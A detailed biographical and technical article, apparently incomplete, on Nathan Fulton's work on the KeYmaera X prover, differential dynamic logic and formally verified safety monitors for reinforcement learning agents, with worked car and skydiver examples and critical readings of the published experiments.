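# Nathan Fulton: formal verification, safe reinforcement learning and industry research

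## What did Nathan Fulton study and build at Carnegie Mellon?

Nathan Fulton is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, reinforcement learning and large language models. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system modelled in logic has a stated property. In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Fulton helped to build KeYmaera X, a program with which engineers prove that the software controlling a car, a train or an aircraft keeps it within safe bounds. Fulton's education and posts, in order:

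- Carthage College: bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics. No official page has the year, but Fulton wrote of the degree in the past tense in 2012.
- Carnegie Mellon University: PhD in computer science, 2018, under André Platzer.
- MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint laboratory of the university and the company: research scientist, years undocumented.
- Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm: senior applied scientist, years undocumented.
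- IBM Research: senior research scientist and manager, the current post, starting year undocumented.

The degrees and employers come from the biography on the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Nathan Fulton* page, and the current team, AI Models for Code and Structured Data, comes from IBM Research's *Nathan Fulton* profile. Neither page gives dates. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Nathan Fulton* entry gives the year of the doctorate and the dissertation title, *Verifiably Safe Autonomy for Cyber-Physical Systems*. The order of the two middle jobs is inferred from publications. In the bibliography *Nathan Fulton*, papers on safe learning run to 2021 and papers on code-writing models begin in 2022, which fits a move to Amazon at about that time but doesn't establish the date.

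### Early work on type systems

Fulton came to verification from programming languages. In a note for the programming conference SPLASH (2012), Fulton recalls working in Mark Mahoney's Storyteller group at Carthage and spending a summer in Jonathan Aldrich's group at Carnegie Mellon, working on extensible languages and security. A programming language's type system rejects certain faulty programs before they run, and an extensible type system lets programmers add new kinds of check. The note accompanied a short paper that Fulton wrote alone, and the abstract in CPS-VO's *Biblio* describes several changes to a language with an extensible type system, all aimed at security.

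Web applications often build database commands by joining strings, some of which a user has typed. Someone who types `';DELETE FROM users--` into a name field may erase the user table. To prevent this, Fulton, Cyrus Omar and Aldrich attached a regular expression (a text pattern) to the type of each string in their 2014 paper, *Statically Typed String Sanitation Inside a Python*. The function that builds the query then accepts only strings whose type rules out quotation marks. If a programmer passes it raw input, the type checker reports an error before the program runs. The checker accepts the input if a replacement has first stripped the quotation marks. They proved that an expression with the type for pattern r always evaluates to a string that matches r.

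The guarantee comes with some imprecision, so the type checker will reject some harmless programs. For example, if a program takes a string that is either "ab" or "cd", splits off the first letter and rejoins the two parts, the type checker tracks only that the first letter is a or c and the second is b or d. It must therefore allow for "ad" as well. Fulton's slides set the goal of a "minimal trusted core", meaning that as little code as possible has to be right for the guarantee to hold. As future work, they list an application to hybrid programs, the language Platzer's group was using to describe cars and aircraft.

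### Hybrid programs and the car model

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software controls physical motion. Platzer's *Publications by André Platzer (with abstracts)* gives cars, aircraft and robots as prime examples. Tests cover finitely many runs, but the machine's speed and the moment at which its software acts vary continuously. A proof can cover every case if it includes both the software and the physics.

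A hybrid program combines ordinary program statements with differential equations. Among the ordinary statements, x := θ assigns the value θ to x, α ; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs either α or β, α* repeats α any number of times, and ?F aborts the run unless F is true. The statement {x′ = θ & F} lets x change at rate θ for any length of time, as long as the condition F, called the evolution domain, stays true. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is Platzer's logic for making claims about hybrid programs. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one.

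The 2015 paper on the new prover, by Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, in *KeYmaera X*, uses a one-line car as its example:

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0  →  [ ( (a := A ∪ a := 0) ; {p′ = v, v′ = a} )* ] v ≥ 0
```

The car starts with a nonnegative speed v. Its controller repeatedly sets the acceleration a to either the positive constant A or zero (coasting). After each choice the car moves, with its position p changing at rate v and v changing at rate a. The claim is that v never becomes negative. The formula doesn't specify which option the controller picks, how long each stretch of motion lasts or how many times the loop repeats, so a single proof covers every combination.

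The proof needs an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and stays true through each pass of the loop. Here v ≥ 0 itself works. It is true at the start by assumption, and it is also the claim to be proved, so the only remaining step is to show that one pass preserves it. Suppose v ≥ 0. If the controller picks A, solving the differential equation gives a speed of v + At after time t, which is at least zero because v ≥ 0, A > 0 and t ≥ 0. If the controller coasts, the speed stays at v. Either way, v ≥ 0 still holds after the pass, and by induction it holds after any number of passes.

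This is a modest claim about a car with no brakes, and it doesn't cover collisions. In the talk that went with the paper, Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) added brakes by letting the controller choose between A and −B, and they restricted the motion to the evolution domain v ≥ 0. Without that domain the theorem would be false, because v − Bt eventually drops below zero. The domain encodes the idea that brakes stop a car and do not send it backwards. But it also means that, while the car moves, v ≥ 0 is true because the model assumes it. A dL proof therefore applies to a real system only to the extent that the model's equations and domains describe that system accurately.

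### KeYmaera X

Most proofs are longer than that one, and no algorithm can find them all because the general problem is undecidable. People have to supply invariants, and software called a prover has to do the long routine parts. The prover may contain mistakes, which can lead it to certify a dangerous controller as safe.

Platzer's group already had a prover, KeYmaera, which Platzer and Jan-David Quesel presented in 2008. Researchers had used it on adaptive cruise control, the European Train Control System and surgical robots. It was monolithic, so every new search method or proof rule added to the code that users had to trust. KeYmaera X was written from scratch around a small kernel. Only the kernel can create a proof certificate, the internal record that a conclusion follows from its premises; the rest of the program can only read certificates. The designers took this arrangement from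 older provers such as Isabelle.

Inside the kernel are 49 axioms of dL and a few ways of applying them. One axiom concerns choice:

```
[a ∪ b]p  ↔  [a]p ∧ [b]p
```

In words, p is true after every run of "a or b" exactly when it is true after every run of a and after every run of b. The letters are placeholders that a rule called uniform substitution fills in. With x := 4 for a, x := 5 for b and x > 3 for p, the axiom splits one question about a choice into two about assignments.

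Substitution can also introduce errors if a prover does not check it. *A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016), by Fulton and Platzer, gives an example that starts from the axiom p → [a]p, which is sound when a cannot affect p. Substituting x ≥ 0 for p and x := x − 1 for a produces the claim that a non-negative number stays non-negative after subtracting 1, which fails at zero. The kernel must detect and reject such substitutions. Because a single algorithm does this check, the axioms can remain plain formulas, nearly verbatim copies of those in Platzer's papers, and a mathematician can inspect them by eye.

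Proving anything by hand from these pieces would be tedious, so KeYmaera X uses tactics, which are scripts that build proofs from steps the kernel checks. The tactic for the car applies induction with v ≥ 0, splits the controller's choice, solves the differential equation on each branch and passes the remaining arithmetic to a solver. A general-purpose tactic called Master does all of this automatically once a user supplies the invariant. A badly written tactic may fail or run forever, but it cannot produce a false theorem, so researchers are free to experiment with proof search. The 2015 paper reports that KeYmaera X automated the roughly 60 percent of steps that had been manual in an existing case study on runtime monitors.

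The 2015 talk compared the amount of code on which soundness depends:

| System | Soundness-critical lines |
|---|---|
| HOL Light (general-purpose prover) | 396 |
| KeYmaera X | 1,682 |
| Isabelle/Pure (general-purpose prover) | 8,113 |
| Coq (general-purpose prover) | 20,000 |
| KeYmaera | 65,989 |
| SpaceEx (automatic analyser for hybrid systems) | 100,000 |

The paper gives only KeYmaera X's size, about 1,700 lines, and omits the comparison. According to the slides, all the numbers are self-reported estimates, and the languages and capabilities differ. HOL Light's kernel is a quarter of the size, so KeYmaera X's is not the smallest among provers in general. The comparison with tools for the same job matters more, and there the difference is very large.

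Users have to trust more than the kernel's 1,682 lines, however. Parsing and printing formulas takes about as much code again. KeYmaera X keeps that code out of the kernel by checking that each printed formula reads back as the original. More seriously, KeYmaera X relies on external solvers for real arithmetic, such as the one in Mathematica, a commercial mathematics package, and a solver error could lead it to accept a false statement. The kernel stores each arithmetic fact as a separate lemma so that users can check it with another solver.

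Five people wrote the 2015 paper: Fulton, Stefan Mitsch, Quesel, Marcus Völp and Platzer. It does not list their individual contributions, and the MIT-IBM biography describes Fulton as "a core developer", so nobody outside the group can tell who built which modules. Quesel brought experience from KeYmaera and was first author of a tutorial on proving with it. Völp held a second affiliation in Dresden. Mitsch's part is the best documented. His *Curriculum Vitae* places him at Carnegie Mellon from November 2012, with KeYmaera X among the project topics, and lists Fulton's thesis under committee service and mentoring. Mitsch and Platzer also developed the prover's working environment, where the difficulty is letting engineers step in when automation stalls. *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2017) describes its design.

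The prover remained in use after Fulton left the group. Platzer says it helped verify ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, the next-generation collision avoidance system for aircraft. A 2025 paper on the publications list of Platzer's present group, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, applies KeYmaera X to a car with a neural-network controller.

### Bellerophon

The tactics of 2015 developed into a language. *Bellerophon* (2017), by Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, combines a small set of connectives (do this then that, try this or else that, repeat, treat each branch separately) with a library of tactics for differential equations. A grant from the Future of Life Institute funded part of the work.

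Their worked example is a skydiver at altitude x with velocity v, which is negative on the way down. Gravity is g, and the drag coefficient r equals a with the parachute closed and the larger value p with it open. The motion follows x′ = v and v′ = r·v² − g. Under an open parachute the diver's speed tends towards √(g/p); call that number c. At each decision the diver may stay in free fall only if v − g·T > −c, where T is the diver's reaction time, and may open the parachute whenever they like. The theorem is that the diver lands no faster than a given safe speed, itself somewhat higher than c. The proof opens with one line:

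```
implyR(1); loop(J, 1); <(QE, QE, unfold)
```

The tactic implyR turns the starting conditions into assumptions. Next, loop performs induction with an invariant J, mainly v > −c, and leaves three goals. The angle bracket assigns a tactic to each goal. The arithmetic solver QE proves that J is true at the start and that J implies a safe landing. For the third goal, unfold breaks up the controller and stops at the differential equations, which a person has to work out.

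With the parachute closed, drag can only slow the fall, so after a time t of at most T the velocity v is at least its old value v₀ minus g·T, and the controller has already checked that this number is above −c. Any reader can see that v ≥ v₀ − g·t ≥ v₀ − g·T > −c implies v > −c, but proving it takes the solver at least 15 minutes on a 32-core machine, because general procedures for real arithmetic scale very badly. The solution is to state the pattern once for arbitrary numbers (if a ≥ b ≥ c > d, then a > d) and apply it. Much of the skill in writing these proofs lies in such hints, which Bellerophon lets people write down.

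The open-parachute case is harder to prove because the diver's velocity approaches −c without ever reaching it. The margin v + c keeps shrinking, so a direct argument from rates of change fails. The proof adds a differential ghost, an extra variable y used only in the proof, with y′ = −½·p·(v − c)·y. (The paper prints this equation without the final factor y, but the calculation needs it.) The quantity y²·(v + c) then has derivative zero, so if it starts at 1, it stays at 1. Since y² cannot be negative, v + c must always be positive. For many systems, the library finds the ghost automatically.

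### The logic of proofs

A tactic is a procedure for finding a proof, so anyone who wants to confirm the result on another machine has to rerun the search or trust whoever ran it first. In their slides, Fulton and Platzer (2016) object that "Tactics are not proofs" and call for evidence that is persistent, permanent and portable.

Their answer was to extend dL with formulas of the form e : φ, which means that e is a proof of φ. The term e is a piece of syntax that one can store, send and inspect. In the paper's example φ is [x := 0 ∪ x := 1] x ≥ 0: whichever of the two assignments runs, x is not negative afterwards. The proof term is:

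```
σ₁i[∪] •← ( (σ₂i[:=] •← j0≥0)  ∧  (σ₃i[:=] •← j1≥0) )
```

The proof term is easiest to read from the inside out. The constants j0≥0 and j1≥0 stand for the arithmetic facts 0 ≥ 0 and 1 ≥ 0. The assignment axiom i[:=] turns 0 ≥ 0 into the statement that x ≥ 0 after x := 0, and does the same for 1. The substitution σ fills in the axiom's placeholders. Then ∧ joins the two results, and the choice axiom i[∪] turns the pair into the claim. The arrow •← means that an equivalence is used from right to left. A checker confirms each step of the term without any searching.

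Fulton and Platzer prove that whenever such a term is valid evidence for φ, φ is true in dL. They also show how to turn terms back into ordinary dL proofs, so that a checker can run on top of KeYmaera X without adding code to the trusted kernel. Models usually leave the controller's choices open, as the car model does, but real control software must pick one. A proof that some run reaches a goal contains the choices that reach it, and Fulton and Platzer envision a program that extracts those choices from an explicit proof term.

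In 2016, the checker was under construction, some of KeYmaera X's purely logical steps had no terms yet, and the arithmetic constants still depended on outside solvers.

Others in the group carried the independent checking further. Rose Bohrer, a co-author of Bellerophon whose early papers carry the name Brandon Bohrer, proved in Isabelle that the theory behind KeYmaera X is sound. Völp, with Vincent Rahli and Ivana Vukotic, did the same in Coq. These 2017 proofs cover the logic, but not whether the kernel's Scala code implements it correctly. In *KeYmaera X Verification*, Bohrer describes the next step, a program that exports proof terms from KeYmaera X and a verified checker that tests them. The group used these on safety proofs in a 2018 paper without Fulton. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* recounts how that project extended to machine code, which Bohrer and colleagues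 ran on a small ground robot.

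## How did Fulton come to work on systems that learn?

Fulton's documented route to this work starts with a grant to Platzer. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, recommended $200,000 for a project called "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems". *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (Kumar, 2016) lists the project's aims and early results. Platzer's group had already analysed the aircraft system ACAS X, but this took a lot of effort, and Platzer proposed to reduce the effort such proofs require for systems that contain AI.

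The group spent the first year on the prover, with public releases of KeYmaera X, new tactics and work on the logic of proofs. Nothing on Kumar's list was about a system that learns. But Fulton presented the grant's work at a Carnegie Mellon workshop on safe AI for cyber-physical systems in April 2016, and the group planned to spend the second year modelling AI-based controllers.

By 2017 Fulton and Platzer had written a technical report on safe reinforcement learning. The conference version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), credits the Institute's grant. Fulton finished the dissertation that year. A 2019 paper that refers readers to two of the dissertation's chapters credits only DARPA, the US defence research agency. An undated Stony Brook University talk announcement from Fulton's student years, *Verified Autonomy*, describes Fulton's research at the time as the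 safety of control systems that use reinforcement learning.

The technical reasons for combining proof and learning are easier to find than personal ones. In the Future of Life Institute's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018), Platzer observes that a self-driving car needs sophisticated software to respond safely to whatever it meets, but that learning makes the software's decisions harder to assure. A proof about a hybrid program usually establishes that a set of actions is safe, but not which of them is useful. In the slides for their 2018 talk, Fulton and Platzer propose using reinforcement learning to choose among them.

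### ModelPlex

A proof in KeYmaera X is about a model, so someone still has to connect it to a running machine. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer developed, does this with arithmetic. It starts from a proved formula of the form

```
init → [ (ctrl ; plant)* ] safe
```

where ctrl is the program of control choices and plant is the differential equations for the motion. From the formula it derives conditions that compare the state before a step with the state after it, along with a proof that any step meeting them is one the model allows. The machine does not have to solve differential equations as it runs. It only substitutes measured numbers.

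The controller monitor tests a proposed action. For the one-line car, whose controller sets the acceleration to A or to zero, the monitor is as follows, with a plus sign marking values after the controller has acted:

```
(a⁺ = A ∨ a⁺ = 0) ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ p⁺ = p
```

The software may pick either acceleration, but it may not alter the speed or the position, which only the motion can change.

The model monitor also tests the motion. If the car accelerated for a time t, its new speed must be v + At and its new position p + vt + At²/2. If it coasted, its speed must still be v and its new position p + vt. Suppose A is 2 m/s² and the car accelerates from 10 m/s for one second. It should reach 12 m/s and cover 11 metres. If the wheels slip and it reaches only 11 m/s, the result fits neither case and the monitor returns false.

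Depending on how ModelPlex derives a monitor, the monitor may be stricter than the model and raise false alarms. A false alarm from a controller monitor makes the car somewhat less efficient, because the car doesn't take an action that was safe. A false alarm from the model monitor can do more harm in the method that Fulton and Platzer built on ModelPlex.

### Justified speculative control

Justified speculative control wraps the two monitors around an ordinary learning algorithm. Each round goes like this:

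1. Check the last observed motion with the model monitor.
2. If the motion fits, keep only the actions that the controller monitor accepts in the current state. If it does not fit, keep every action.
3. Let the learner pick one of the actions that remain.
4. Carry out the action, observe the new state and the reward, and update the learner.

The learner may be a simple table or a neural network, since the method only filters its options. Under Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem, every state the agent reaches during and after training is safe if two conditions hold. The formula above must be proved in KeYmaera X, and the model of the environment must be accurate, meaning that whenever ctrl allows an action, plant allows the motion that follows.

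The argument is an induction on the number of steps. The proof of the formula supplies an invariant, which holds at the start. The controller monitor ensures that the next action belongs to ctrl, and the accuracy condition ensures that the motion belongs to plant, so the invariant still holds after the step. The model monitor never returns false in such an environment, so the agent never gets the unrestricted set of actions, as it would after a false alarm. The theorem extends to the finished policy, the rule by which the trained agent picks an action in each state, only if designers also supply a fallback policy known to be safe. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Platzer advises keeping the monitors on after training, because few people can write a provably correct implementation of a learning algorithm.

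The method also assumes that the agent observes its whole state directly. Fulton took up learning from camera images later, at IBM.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, an invited paper of 2018, Fulton and Platzer apply the monitors to a car approaching a fixed obstacle. The car can accelerate at A or brake at B, and a disturbance such as a slope adds up to d to its acceleration. It reconsiders its choice at least every T seconds. Braking is permitted only if the clear road ahead is longer than

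```
v² / (2(B − d))
```

and accelerating only if it is longer than

```
vT + (A + d)T²/2 + (v + (A + d)T)² / (2(B − d))
```

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², with a disturbance of at most 1 m/s² either way and a reaction time of one second. In the worst case it brakes at only 5 m/s², so it needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If it accelerates first, it may gain 3 m/s and travel 21.5 metres before it can react, and stopping from 23 m/s takes another 52.9 metres, for a total of 74.4 metres. The monitor therefore permits only braking when there are 60 metres of clear road, but with 80 metres it lets the learner choose either action.

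These distances assume the largest disturbance at every moment, however unlikely. Fulton and Platzer defend this choice by pointing out that a disturbance with a 5 percent probability may still happen during a long drive.

"Speculative" in the name refers to the unrestricted set of actions. When the observed motion does not fit the equations, the proof no longer supports any action, and one that was proved safe in the model may lead into an obstacle. Fulton and Platzer conclude that the agent is justified in trying actions outside the proved set. The argument is reasonable, but it treats all errors alike. A model that is slightly wrong about friction may still correctly imply that a car should brake before a wall, and the basic algorithm drops that constraint along with all the others.

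A modified version recovers some of it by replacing the model monitor's true-or-false output with a number for how far the observed motion is from the predicted motion. While the observed motion doesn't match the model, the learner gets rewards for reducing that number, which steers the agent back towards states where the proof applies.

### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car. The follower should neither hit the leader nor lose track of it. The learner was Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state. After training, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking would not have prevented a crash. With an accurate model, the results were:

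| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Held steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The theorem predicts the zeros, but the evidence on learning is much weaker. Fulton and Platzer write that their method had "significantly fewer fall-behind states", but their table shows nearly six times as many. The method held steady more often than ordinary Q-learning, but even after 100,000 steps it did so from under 4 percent of starting states. A follower that always drops back satisfies the safety condition, and most of the learned behaviour was not much better than that. Ordinary Q-learning was also a weak baseline, since it still crashed from four in five starting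 states after 100,000 steps. Fulton and Platzer call the experiments preliminary and leave better learning algorithms to future work.

They then deliberately broke the accuracy condition by shifting the cars' relative position by two units with a probability of 5 percent. Justified speculative control crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500 each time. So in this simulation, small errors caused few crashes under justified speculative control, although no theorem covers this case.

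The modified version did somewhat better with larger errors. At a perturbation of 25 percent it had 16 crashes, against 18 for the basic method. At 50 percent the basic method had 41 crashes. The paper gives 34 for the modified version, but the slides by Fulton and Platzer give 24, without explaining the difference. The modified version therefore prevented either about a sixth or about two fifths of the crashes, depending on which figure is correct.

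### Model update learning

The 2018 guarantee held only where the single model was accurate. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces that model with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and pair of monitors.

Writing a separate proof for every candidate would take too long, so they generate candidates with verification-preserving model updates. Such an update takes a dL formula and the Bellerophon tactic that proves it, and produces a changed formula and a tactic that proves the new one. This is possible because a tactic is a program that other programs can edit. One update adds a disturbance to the differential equations, enlarges the controller's safety margins to match, and adjusts the proof. Another sets a stationary obstacle moving in a circle and requires the controller to stay clear of the whole circle. A more ambitious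 update needs no starting model. It takes recorded data and a safety requirement, and computes a controller, a proof and linear equations that fit the data.

After each action the running system takes, model update learning discards every candidate whose model monitor rejects the observed motion. It then allows an action only if the controller monitor of every remaining candidate accepts it.

Suppose the designers of the car in the earlier example do not know whether its brakes deliver 6 or 4 m/s². The car is travelling at 20 m/s with 80 metres of clear road. Accelerating is allowed under the strong-brake model, but it needs 109.7 metres under the weak-brake model. Braking is allowed under both, so the car brakes. One second later it has slowed by 6 m/s. Weak brakes could have slowed it by at most 5 m/s, even with the maximum disturbance of 1 m/s², so the algorithm drops the weak-brake model.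 The car is now travelling at 14 m/s with 63 metres left. Accelerating would need 63.7 metres under the discarded model but needs only 44.4 metres under the strong-brake model, so the learner is free to accelerate.

In an active version, the algorithm sometimes chooses an action because it will rule out a candidate model, but only if the action is safe under all the candidates. If such an action exists in every state for every wrong candidate, the set shrinks to the accurate model with probability one. Otherwise the agent may never find out which model is right, though this does not affect safety.

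The safety theorem assumes that one of the initial candidate models is accurate and that there is always an action that all the remaining models allow. The algorithm never discards the accurate model, because observed behavior never violates that model's monitor. Every action the agent takes therefore satisfies the accurate model's controller monitor, and that model's safety proof applies throughout, even if the agent hasn't identified which model is accurate.

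"Off-model" in the title therefore means that the system may depart from the model its designers began with, provided that another model on their list is accurate. If none is, the agent can come to harm before observation exposes the problem. For example, a pedestrian who has so far walked along the pavement still fits a model in which pedestrians never cross the road. If observation does rule out every candidate, the requirement that an action be safe under all remaining models excludes nothing, so the published algorithm allows every action, as the 2018 method did. Fulton and Platzer suggest turning to an unverified model then, as a last resort. Platzer is blunter about the case in which all the assumptions are completely wrong, saying that "magic is needed instead".

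The update that learns equations from data does not remove the condition either, because its proof is about the learned equations, and only the data support the belief that they describe the machine. Designers do gain the option of listing several possibilities instead of relying on one, but a longer list makes the agent more cautious at the start, when it has to satisfy every candidate.

Fulton and Platzer returned to cruise control for their main experiment. The follower's acceleration was multiplied by an unknown factor that changed in each of 1,000 training episodes. Model update learning had no crashes and collected more reward than justified speculative control, which had 204 crashes. The candidate models came from updates designed for this kind of error, whereas the 2018 method had a single model without the factor. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of well-chosen candidates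 but doesn't test how the method performs with poor ones. In another simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian, and the algorithm restored the full set of candidates between the two tasks.

Fulton and Platzer also translated ModelPlex's monitors from C into Python by hand, so the proofs did not cover the code they ran in their discrete-state simulation. A translation error could have invalidated the guarantee, and no prover would have detected it. They note that the verified compilation method from Bohrer's project would solve this problem, but they did not use it for these experiments.

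### Later work on shields

Researchers now often call this kind of filter a shield. Two 2025 papers that Platzer co-authored without Fulton extend the idea.

A finite list suits a question such as whether a pedestrian will cross, but it is awkward for a quantity that varies continuously, such as the slope of a railway track. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on justified speculative control and replaces the list with unknown quantities in a single model. Designers prove the controller safe for any bounds on those quantities. The shield starts with wide bounds and narrows them as measurements arrive, so a train can brake later once there is more data about the track.

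Their measurements are noisy, so a bound may be wrong. Each statistical inference therefore uses up part of a fixed "safety budget", and the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of at least one minus that budget. This departs from the worst-case reasoning of 2018, though in most tests the budget was only one in ten million per episode. In a simulation based on ACAS X, an agent without a shield averaged 987 crashes during training, and agents with the adaptive shield had none. The adaptive shield barely reduced performance, with an average return of 6.6 against 6.7 without a shield, while a shield that could not update its bounds reached only 4.5. As in 2019, the guarantee holds only if the model describes the real environment for some value of the unknowns.

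Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used justified speculative control as a shield for a neural network that drives on a simulated highway. Hard braking was rare in the network's training. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the network alone crashed in 99.6 percent of 1,000 runs, and with the shield it never crashed. A simpler safeguard, which replaces any unsafe action with a fallback, also prevented every crash and earned the same average reward as the shield.

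To get this result, Prebet and colleagues had to change the method. The simulator's physics differed from their dL model so often that the original model monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. They replaced the monitor with a looser test of whether the car was still in a state from which, according to the proof, braking could prevent a collision. They also had to relax the speed limits in that test, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. With a second network, they found a few simulated crashes that happened despite full braking, which their proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes, which disappeared with a finer step.

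## How did Fulton's first period at IBM extend safe learning?

Justified speculative control and model update learning assume that the positions and speeds of nearby objects are known. In the experiments a simulator supplied them, but a car on the road has to estimate them from camera images and may get them wrong. Fulton's GitHub profile describes the first period at IBM Research, before the move to Amazon, as a continuation of the doctoral work on hybrid systems. Fulton spent much of that period working on learning from images.

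Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list three assumptions that proofs about such machines make: the system knows where the relevant objects are, its designers know what every vehicle might do, and their equations predict the resulting motion. Model update learning had relaxed the last two assumptions but not the first. In a dL model of a car approaching a stop sign, the controller can read the sign's position as a number m, whereas a real car must first detect the sign with its camera.

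Fulton and colleagues reject test driving as an alternative to proof because it would take an unrealistic number of miles and would have to start again after even a small change to the software.

### Template matching and the patent

Their first system, FOSSIL, learned to play the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird collects seed while avoiding a coyote and a car. A person labels a sample picture of each dangerous object. FOSSIL searches every frame for matches, converts them into coordinates and blocks moves that break a safety rule, such as moving right when the coyote is close on that side. The seed needs no label because it affects the score but not safety, and the neural network can learn about it from the whole frame, which it also receives.

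US patent 11513520, IBM's *Formally safe symbolic reinforcement learning on visual inputs*, covers this design. IBM applied for it in December 2019 and received it in November 2022. The inventors are Fulton, Nathan Hunt, Subhro Das and Trong Nghia Hoang. The main claim is a method that finds objects by template matching, maps them to coordinates, computes the safe actions from a safety specification and prevents the agent from taking any others. Further claims cover vehicles on land, in the air and in water. Fulton's IBM Research profile lists a Japanese and a Chinese patent alongside it.

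Another claim covers learning the rules from observation. For example, if moving right shifts the agent by 1 to 5 pixels and an obstacle on its right moves 2 pixels left at each step, the system allows a move to the right only when the obstacle is more than 7 pixels away. The system looks only one step ahead, so an agent may still enter a position with no safe move.

The inventors wrote their constraints in dL notation but, despite the patent's title, did not prove them. The constraints covered positions but not speeds. In Road Runner, the template matching made errors, and the system kept the agent safe in most but not all training episodes. It scored lower than an unconstrained agent, partly because the game can reward recklessness. Near the end of the first level, a player gets more points by dying to collect seed than by surviving.

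Fulton and colleagues also tested the popular suggestion of penalising the learner whenever it proposes a blocked action, so that it learns the safety rules. They trained agents on a simple game of Xs and Os, then enlarged the dangerous Os so that the rules no longer kept agents far enough away from them. The penalties lowered performance and did not steer the agents away from unsafe states. A variant that learned the effects of its own actions and built new constraints did far better, in experiments that they call exploratory. They now describe the 2018 idea of rewarding the agent for closing the gap between model and reality as "not a particularly principled approach".

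### Verifiably safe reinforcement learning

The next system, VSRL (verifiably safe reinforcement learning), combined image recognition with proved constraints. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues describe it in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Hunt, of MIT, was the first of six authors and Fulton the second.

The designers take two steps before training the agent. First, they train an object detector. They need only one picture of each safety-relevant object and one background, because a program makes the training images by pasting the objects onto the background at random places and angles. The detector estimates the probability that each small block of pixels contains the centre of an object of a given type. It reports an object where that probability is at least one half and no neighbouring block has a higher one. Second, the designers prove a controller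 safe in KeYmaera X and extract a controller monitor from the proof.

During training, each step goes as follows:

1. The learner receives the image and picks an action.
2. The detector converts the image into coordinates.
3. The monitor checks whether the action is safe at those coordinates.
4. If it is, the agent carries it out. If not, VSRL picks one of the safe actions at random and carries that out instead.

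The proved constraint leaves room for errors in perception. For a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle at speed v, it allows an acceleration a only if

```
2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)
```

where d is the measured distance, B the braking power and T the longest time between decisions. (Hunt and colleagues print the distance as x − o, which would put the obstacle behind a vehicle that can only go forwards. The formula makes sense with o − x.) If the detector places both the vehicle and the obstacle to within ε/2, the measured distance is wrong by at most ε, so the formula subtracts ε.

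Suppose the detector locates each object to within 1 metre, so ε is 2 metres. A car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 6 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² and react within a second. If it accelerates for that second and then brakes, it needs 61.3 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows the car to accelerate only if the measured distance is more than 63.3 metres. At a measured 62 metres it blocks acceleration, because the true distance may be only 60.

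### The assumptions behind the theorem

The safety theorem says that an agent using VSRL stays safe throughout training, and its proof is an induction like that of 2018. It has four assumptions:

- The detector places every safety-relevant object within a known distance ε of its true position.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and after any series of safe actions it still has a safe action available.
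- The equations of motion allow everything that can happen in the environment, as far as safety is concerned.
- The model of the controller is correct in the same sense.

In the 2020 preprint of the same title, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues called all four "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". In the published version they call the first one strong. They write that nobody had a method for verifying that a detector's errors stay within a bound, and that there was no compelling evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail. For instance, a safety margin can allow for a detector that places a pedestrian a metre or two off, but not for one that misses the pedestrian entirely.

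Besides bounded errors, the formal statement requires the detected positions, and not just the true ones, to change as the equations allow. If errors vary from frame to frame, a parked car may seem to jump back and forth. A model with a stationary obstacle rules out such jumps even when each error is within the bound, so the designers would have to allow for them in the model.

VSRL also leaves out the model monitor, which justified speculative control uses to detect when the motion no longer fits the equations. Hunt and colleagues assume an accurate model and leave learning or repairing one to future work. VSRL therefore went further on perception than the doctoral work but, unlike that work, could not recover from a wrong model.

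Hunt and colleagues also prove results about reward. They treat the safety check as part of the environment, so that an unsafe action has the same effect as a randomly chosen safe one. They prove that every policy in this altered environment matches a safe policy in the original with the same expected reward. The best policy in the altered environment therefore matches the best safe policy in the original. The preprint also claimed that any learning algorithm that finds the best policy without VSRL finds the best safe policy with it, but the published theorems do not include this claim. An algorithm's convergence guarantee carries over only if the guarantee does not depend on special properties of the original environment.

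### Experiments with VSRL

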